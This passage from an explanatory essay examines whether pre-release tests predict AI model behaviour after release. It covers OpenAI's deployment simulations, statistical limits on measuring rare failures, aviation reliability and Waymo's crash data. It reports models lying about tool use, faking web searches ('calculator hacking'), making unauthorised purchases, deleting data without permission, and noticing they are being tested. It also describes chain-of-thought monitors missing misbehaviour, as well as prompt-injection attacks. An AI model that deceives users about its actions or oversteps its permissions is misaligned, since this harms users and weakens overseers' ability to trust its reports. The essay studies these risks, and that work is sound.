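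The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and that same October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. The company aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states allege the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, and cite sycophancy as evidence.

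OpenAI again had to choose between conflicting results before a release in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an offline evaluation in which simulated users try to get harmful responses from the model over long conversations. On self-harm, 9.9% of the model's responses broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI still released the model, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

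As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead despite a warning sign when an online experiment looked better. This time, the experiment had measured the harm in question. Both results could be correct, because the offline evaluation was deliberately harder than ordinary use. But the online result is reassuring only if the experiment included enough conversations about self-harm to reveal an increase.

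## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

OpenAI's two checks on self-harm in August 2026 may have disagreed because simulated users who try to provoke harmful responses send different messages from ordinary users. Researchers call this kind of difference between testing and actual use a distribution shift.

As with the drug that helped only patients with a certain enzyme, a new mix of familiar cases is enough to change the average. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about writing and 5% of conversations about medicine, and people use it for nothing else. Its overall failure rate is a weighted average:

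failure rate = (share about writing × 1%) + (share about medicine × 5%)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations about medicine and 1% of all others. If 10% of test conversations are about medicine, it fails 1.4% of the time in the test. If 40% of real conversations are about medicine, the same chatbot fails 2.6% of the time after release. A company that knows the real share of medical conversations can calculate this before release. But if people also start asking about tax, which the test left out, the company can't calculate the overall failure rate because it has no rate for tax.

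### Why use differs from testing

People give a model tasks that nobody tested, and they can't easily tell which of these it will do well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, which Konrad and colleagues cited against giving a model a single permit. Some consultants worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks in developing and marketing a product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Another assignment was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average of 19 percentage points fewer.

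Anyone who had tested GPT-4 only on the product tasks would have expected it to help with the business case too. The researchers picked the case because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer models might well solve the case, but they will have other weak spots that a company's tests may miss.

Users also adapt to a model. A programmer who finds that a new model reliably fixes small bugs may soon let it rewrite whole programs. Nobody asked the previous model to do that, so the company has no records of such requests to use in its tests. The better the new model, the more its users' requests are likely to change.

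A model's behaviour also depends on the tools and instructions around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes tests in realistic workplace software. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of these tests. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. A company that tests a model with such instructions will therefore learn little about how it behaves when a customer removes them.

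Attackers cause a more extreme shift because they look for inputs on which a model fails. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 known attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks months before Astra's release, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that people will design for Astra.

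Finally, the company may change the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had updated the version in ChatGPT by August.

### Equal scores, different models

A model can fail in a new setting because its training data rewarded the wrong thing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A program had to use the ink to get the best possible score on the training photographs, so two programs trained on them should both rely on it.

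D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Suppose a program has to predict a quantity y from two instruments, with readings x₁ and x₂, and in all the available data both readings equal y. Then every program of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

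is always right, whatever the value of w. Now a hospital installs the program, and its second instrument is broken and always shows 0. The program with w = 1 is still always right, the one with w = 0 always predicts 0, and the one with w = 0.5 predicts half the true value. Statisticians would say that w is not identifiable from the original data, meaning that no amount of such data could single out its value. A million more test cases in which the instruments agree would give all three programs a perfect score.

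Details as arbitrary as the random numbers with which training starts may determine which model the company gets. To find out how much such details matter, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained the same systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only these details. In every field, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on stress tests, which are designed to check a particular behaviour. The difficulty of the new conditions alone doesn't explain these differences, because it would have made all the models worse by about the same amount.

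A stress test can compare results for different groups of people, or use data that differ in a known way, such as photographs from another camera. It can also change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A tester might ask a chatbot the same medical question twice, once in the style of a doctor and once in the style of a frightened teenager.

The systems in this study were much narrower than today's chatbots, but companies still choose between candidate models with similar scores. OpenAI did so when it picked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A stress test for sycophancy might have distinguished that version from the other candidates.

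### Replaying real conversations

Testing a new model on what people recently asked the old one can reduce the gap between tests and use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call a prefix, and remove everything after it.
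2. The candidate model, X, writes the next response to each prefix.
3. An automated system searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. The rate of misbehaviour c in the simulation, r_c(X → Y), is their forecast of r_c(X), its rate after release.
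5. If the company releases X, they apply the same grading to real conversations with it. They check whether they missed any new misbehaviour, whether they predicted rises and falls correctly, and how close their forecasts were.

The last step makes the method a better test of behavioural evidence than an ordinary evaluation is, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about using tools. GPT-5 graded the responses.

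They reconstructed forecasts for the earlier releases afterwards, but fixed the main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to assume that each misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Since these are much harder than ordinary ones, the researchers used earlier releases to estimate how a failure rate x on the prompts relates to a rate q in real use:

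log q = α log x + β

### How good were the forecasts?

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
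| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best at forecasting how often models would lie about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

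On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and usually remain so in the next model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts.

Predicting changes is harder. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where every model scored perfectly, so the prompts couldn't show any change. Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation correctly predicted 8 and the prompts 9.

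To score the forecasted rates themselves, Williams and colleagues used a penalty that is lower the more probable a forecast made the actual outcome. For a forecast p and K cases of misbehaviour in N real responses, it is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

By this measure, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its bad forecasts were far enough off to cancel out the gain. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was hard to beat as a forecast. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

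Before release, however, a company can see only which rates the simulation predicts will change that much, not which ones will. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. OpenAI has since begun comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out.

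The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and implied a large fall, but the rate tripled. The forecast for emotional reliance was also wrong about the direction of change, which matters more after what happened with GPT-4o.

The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these forecasts were not significantly better than either of the simpler methods. OpenAI then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but the team had not seen the outcomes. These beat the Challenging Prompts, but the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake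 that had made the prompts look worse than they were. The researchers do not treat the advantage as confirmed.

### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because users have changed what they type. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own real conversations. Writing r(5.4 → 5.4) for the resulting rate, they could split the error in two:

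r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The left side compares the real rate with the forecast. In the ratio r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4), the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. In r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2), only the conversations differ. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of 2.5 from the simulation and 1.2 from the change in conversations.

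The simulation was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying a model's own conversations reproduced the real rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. But the method had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April.

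Changes in conversations caused only small errors, which is encouraging but expected when similar people use two similar chatbots a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI was also adjusting the model's instructions during that time.

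The method also simulates only one response at a time. Everything before that response comes from a conversation with the old model, so the simulation can't show a new model gradually drawing a user into a delusion. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve. The method doesn't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages either.

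### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Williams and colleagues tested how recognisable the simulation was by having GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure was 98.9% to 100%, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

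They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for thoughts about how somebody would grade or monitor it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% and 76% of cases in two sets of tests for deception and cheating. Real prompts therefore have an advantage over invented ones, even when both cover the same subjects.

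### Agents that use tools

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is harder to simulate than a chatbot. It may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times during one task, and each result affects what it does next. The company can't recreate every file and website as it was. If the company instead connects an untested model to live systems, the model may do the damage the test was supposed to predict.

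OpenAI has a second model invent the tools' responses. To make them realistic, this model can look at what happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from some network services without changing them. OpenAI showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about what it would get by guessing (50%).

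The method has had at least one success with agents. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, the simulation predicted that the model would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's staff used it for coding. When OpenAI monitored the staff's real use, it found increases similar in size to those predicted.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI ran it and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs made little difference, since Astra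 still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

The monitor is another possible source of error. It relies heavily on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Flags could therefore have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor missed more. The monitor may also underrate kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which staff removed the description of one known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still noticed most of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated serious.

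OpenAI also cautions that these simulations are better evidence about risks inside the company than about risks in public use. Its engineers give agents different tasks than most customers do, and are less likely to attack the agents.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

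Conversations that were two or three years old were thus still useful for predicting how new models would behave. Tests using them even predicted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, although no earlier model was known to do it. The forecasts were much worse where people's use of AI had changed most since 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat, the source of the old conversations, consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

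### How could a company know that new use resembles old?

OpenAI could forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 without knowing why. A model's behaviour in tests can predict its behaviour after release without a mechanistic explanation, at least when people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and the company needs some evidence that they will.

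Part of this evidence is available before release. Replaying the current model's conversations shows whether the simulation is realistic. Comparing forecasts for several past releases with what happened after each one shows how much users' behaviour usually changes from one model to the next. This record supports a forecast for another modest update, but it is much weaker evidence about the first model that can work alone for a week.

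During a staged rollout, the company could train a program to distinguish conversations with the first 1% of users from those used in the simulation. If the program does no better than guessing, it has not detected a shift. If it does better, the company can examine how the new conversations differ. If they are mostly familiar requests in new proportions, the company can correct the forecast by adjusting the shares in the weighted average. Requests unlike any in the simulation need new tests. The company should also repeat the comparison later, because users take time to discover what a model can do.

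Some differences between testing and use after release don't matter, such as users starting to greet the chatbot by a new name. Others that look just as small may change the model's behaviour completely, like the broken instrument in the example with two readings. Stress tests can help tell these apart by changing one feature at a time, but only for features that somebody has thought to vary.

Test results can't be compared with behaviour after release for a use that has never occurred. If a firm wants to give a model sole control of its computer network for a month, it has no past conversations to replay. It could run the model on a simulated network for an hour, a day and a week, and check whether the shorter runs predicted the longer ones. If they did, the firm would have some reason to expect the model to behave well for the month. It would still be assuming that nothing important first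 appears after the first week, and that the real network contains nothing important that the simulated one lacks.

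## Can testing rule out a rare catastrophe?

A firm that wants to let a model run its computer network for a month has to worry about what its simulation leaves out. But even if the simulation were perfect and every test run were a fair sample of real use, the firm could still miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. Researchers call the chance of very rare but very harmful outcomes tail risk, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how much testing it takes to put a limit on it.

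### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails disastrously in a share p of conversations, and its maker checks n conversations chosen at random from real use. Each one goes well with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, all n go well with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose all n did go well. A high failure rate would make that surprising, so the company can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

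(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A million clean conversations therefore show that the chatbot probably fails less than 3 times in a million. If it holds a billion conversations a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the company would have to check about 1.1 trillion conversations, or three years of traffic, and find no failures. At any scale, testers need about three years' worth of use without a failure to show that one happens less than once a year on average.

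A single failure among the n conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the bound is 6/n even when it finds none.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

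In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait, but it is still long.

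| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper measurement would take longer.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed five bugs. If progress continued at the same pace, the program would need about 17 fixes to reach the aviation standard, even if it handled only one input a minute. Finding the last of those bugs would take around 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than real use, because frequent bugs show up early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a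 third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it may be. So after each fix, engineers need a new period without failures before they can be as confident as they were. The same applies to a company that has retrained its AI model.

### What does a clean record predict?

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at some unknown constant rate λ, and that the observer starts with no idea what λ is, treating every value as equally plausible. After the clean period, high rates have become less plausible, and the observer's belief about λ follows the curve

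t₀e^(−λt₀)

For any given λ, the system survives a further time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So a system that has run for a year without a disaster has an even chance of running another year without one, and about a 9% chance of running another ten. The same belief curve gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t₀, which matches the rule of three.

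That seems too pessimistic, since nobody is so ignorant about a system they have built. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the starting belief is unrealistic, and ask how much the observer would have to know beforehand. In their example, engineers want at least an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To be 50% confident after a clean test, they might have to be 46% confident before it. The test would then add four percentage points, and the rest of their confidence would come from whatever had convinced them beforehand.

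One possible source of such confidence is a good record with earlier products. If a company has released n systems and none caused a catastrophe, and it started out knowing nothing about its chances, the probability that the next one will also be safe is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten safe models, the formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh will be safe, which leaves an 8% chance that it won't be. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

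Bridge builders have better prior knowledge than software testers. They can design a bridge for twice the expected load and trust it with a normal one, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. This reasoning doesn't work for software, where a tiny change in the input can change the output completely. Mathematical proof could help in principle, but a proof covers a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For a chatbot, somebody would first have to define "dangerous help" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A reliable account of the mechanism inside the model would also provide prior knowledge, but nobody has one.

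About 20 years later, the two researchers reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers could by then simulate very long periods of use, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. The same doubts apply to AI companies, which can generate millions of test conversations in a day and have other models grade them.

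Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had only shown how much failure-free operation a given reliability claim requires. Other engineers had wrongly cited them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which nobody could verify software. How much testing is feasible depends on the system. A few lines of code in a nuclear plant's shutdown system are much easier to test than air traffic control software.

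### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are probably the most favourable real case for behavioural evidence. Crashes are easy to recognise, US rules require companies to report them, and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported that its cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (Waymo, 2026). By the end of June, Waymo's safety data showed a 95% reduction over 271 million miles. The June figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be more than about 15% of the human rate.

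Waymo's researchers compare its cars with a benchmark for human drivers, because nobody randomly assigned trips to one or the other. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues calculate the benchmark from police reports and estimates of miles driven, using the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and give more weight to the districts where it drives most. Location matters a great deal, since the benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

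Random assignment would have balanced everything else too. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. These differences could easily shift the result, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because the benchmark for serious crashes would have to be about 20 times too high. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re checked the effect of older cars, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent models driven by people.

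An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found a smaller but still large benefit (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's president said the current data collection system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

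Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets, even without an explanation of how the driving software makes its decisions. It is weaker evidence about the current version of that software, because Waymo combines miles driven by many versions to get a large enough sample. Because the record comes from driving on public roads, Waymo has to rely on a separate safety review before releasing a version. Waymo also says that its crash statistics aren't meant to settle whether a system is safe enough.

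### What about deaths?

In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The figure comes from the rule of three. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than twelve years to drive that far.

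Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about 16 months. However, RAND's figure applied only to a fleet with no deaths, and the national death rate includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo hardly drives. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. For indirect evidence, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

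Ten years after RAND's estimate, the company with the best record in the industry can make a convincing statistical claim about serious injuries but not yet about deaths. Fatal crashes are more common than the AI failures people worry about. They happen every day, each harms only a few people, and investigators can study them afterwards.

### When the whole fleet has the same fault

Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault can appear in all of them at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic in many places. That month the company also issued a software recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

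Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Ordinarily only a few cars ask at a time, but a power cut puts many in difficulty at once, so even a long record of ordinary days can't show how well the staff would cope. Waymo's crash statistics also miss part of the problem, because they include a stopped Waymo that another vehicle hits but not one that only blocks a fire engine.

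Shared faults also undermine the rule of three, which assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one car fails each day, and the company will soon notice. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail at once, on average once every 1,000 days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in the first 100 days. Anyone who counted those days as 100,000 independent trials would put the upper bound at 3 failures per 100,000 car-days, when the true rate is 100.

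The company really had 100 trials, one per day, so the rule of three would have given a bound of 3%, which is correct but not very useful. A fleet of thousands of cars that has been through one power cut has likewise provided only one observation of how it handles them. AI chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. Millions of conversations with one model are millions of separate tests of how it handles ordinary requests, but they may include no test of an event that affects every conversation at once, such as a faulty update or a widely shared trick for getting round the model's safeguards.

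### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats a firm refusal of a dangerous request the same as a refusal from a model that was very close to answering. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Measuring how close the model came to answering can yield more information from the same number of requests.

This is the starting point of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They define the elicitation probability of a request as the probability that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. The highest elicitation probability among a hundred requests might be one in a million. Among a thousand, it will usually be higher, because a larger sample is more likely to include a request that is unusually good at producing the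 behaviour. They found that this maximum often grows in a regular way, so they could extend the trend to much larger numbers of requests.

An invented example shows how the forecast works. It writes each probability as 10⁻ˣ, and x halves whenever the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | x | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
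| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | about 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.75 | about 1 in 6 |

A company that sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong. From the trend, it could infer that 100,000 requests may include one that triggers the bad behaviour about one time in six.

To make such forecasts, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score

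ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line. If ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then

−log n = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time,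 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ones. In other experiments, the researchers forecast risks for up to 500,000 requests. Overall, their forecasts covered up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, because this takes little compute. Counting every useful answer requires generating many responses to each request. A smaller experiment did this with the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time.

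The method assumes no distribution shift, so it doesn't allow for attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. It also relies on only ten data points, and a different test sample may give a different line. Jones and colleagues expect the method could extend to billions of requests, but they didn't test this because checking the forecasts would have meant generating that many requests.

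A more basic difficulty is that the method needs near misses, meaning requests that make a failure somewhat more likely. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only when a message contains a certain ten-digit code. Messages without the code don't raise the elicitation probability, so if no test message contains it, the ten highest scores will show no trace of the fault. The forecast works for failures whose likelihood varies gradually across requests, and a test sample can't show that all serious failures are of this kind.

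### Making rare failures common

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but it can reveal harmful responses that small samples miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When they took only the single most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The models' ranking also changed, as Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but not after 1,000 responses per question.

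To avoid so much sampling, the researchers use a method called importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then sample from the unsafe copy, where harmful answers are common, and correct for having used the wrong model. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k samples is

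(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, while the unsafe copy gives it once in 10. Each appearance of that answer in the copy's responses counts for 1/1,000, because the copy gives it 1,000 times as often as the original. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer will appear about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

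Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples for each question and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, though they tested only 20 leading questions for each.

Because the estimates took little compute, the researchers could study how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The risk of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million responses, but to the most effective rewording of it about 19% of the time. A company can therefore test a question thousands of times, find it safe, and still be wrong about how the model will respond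 when a user words it slightly differently.

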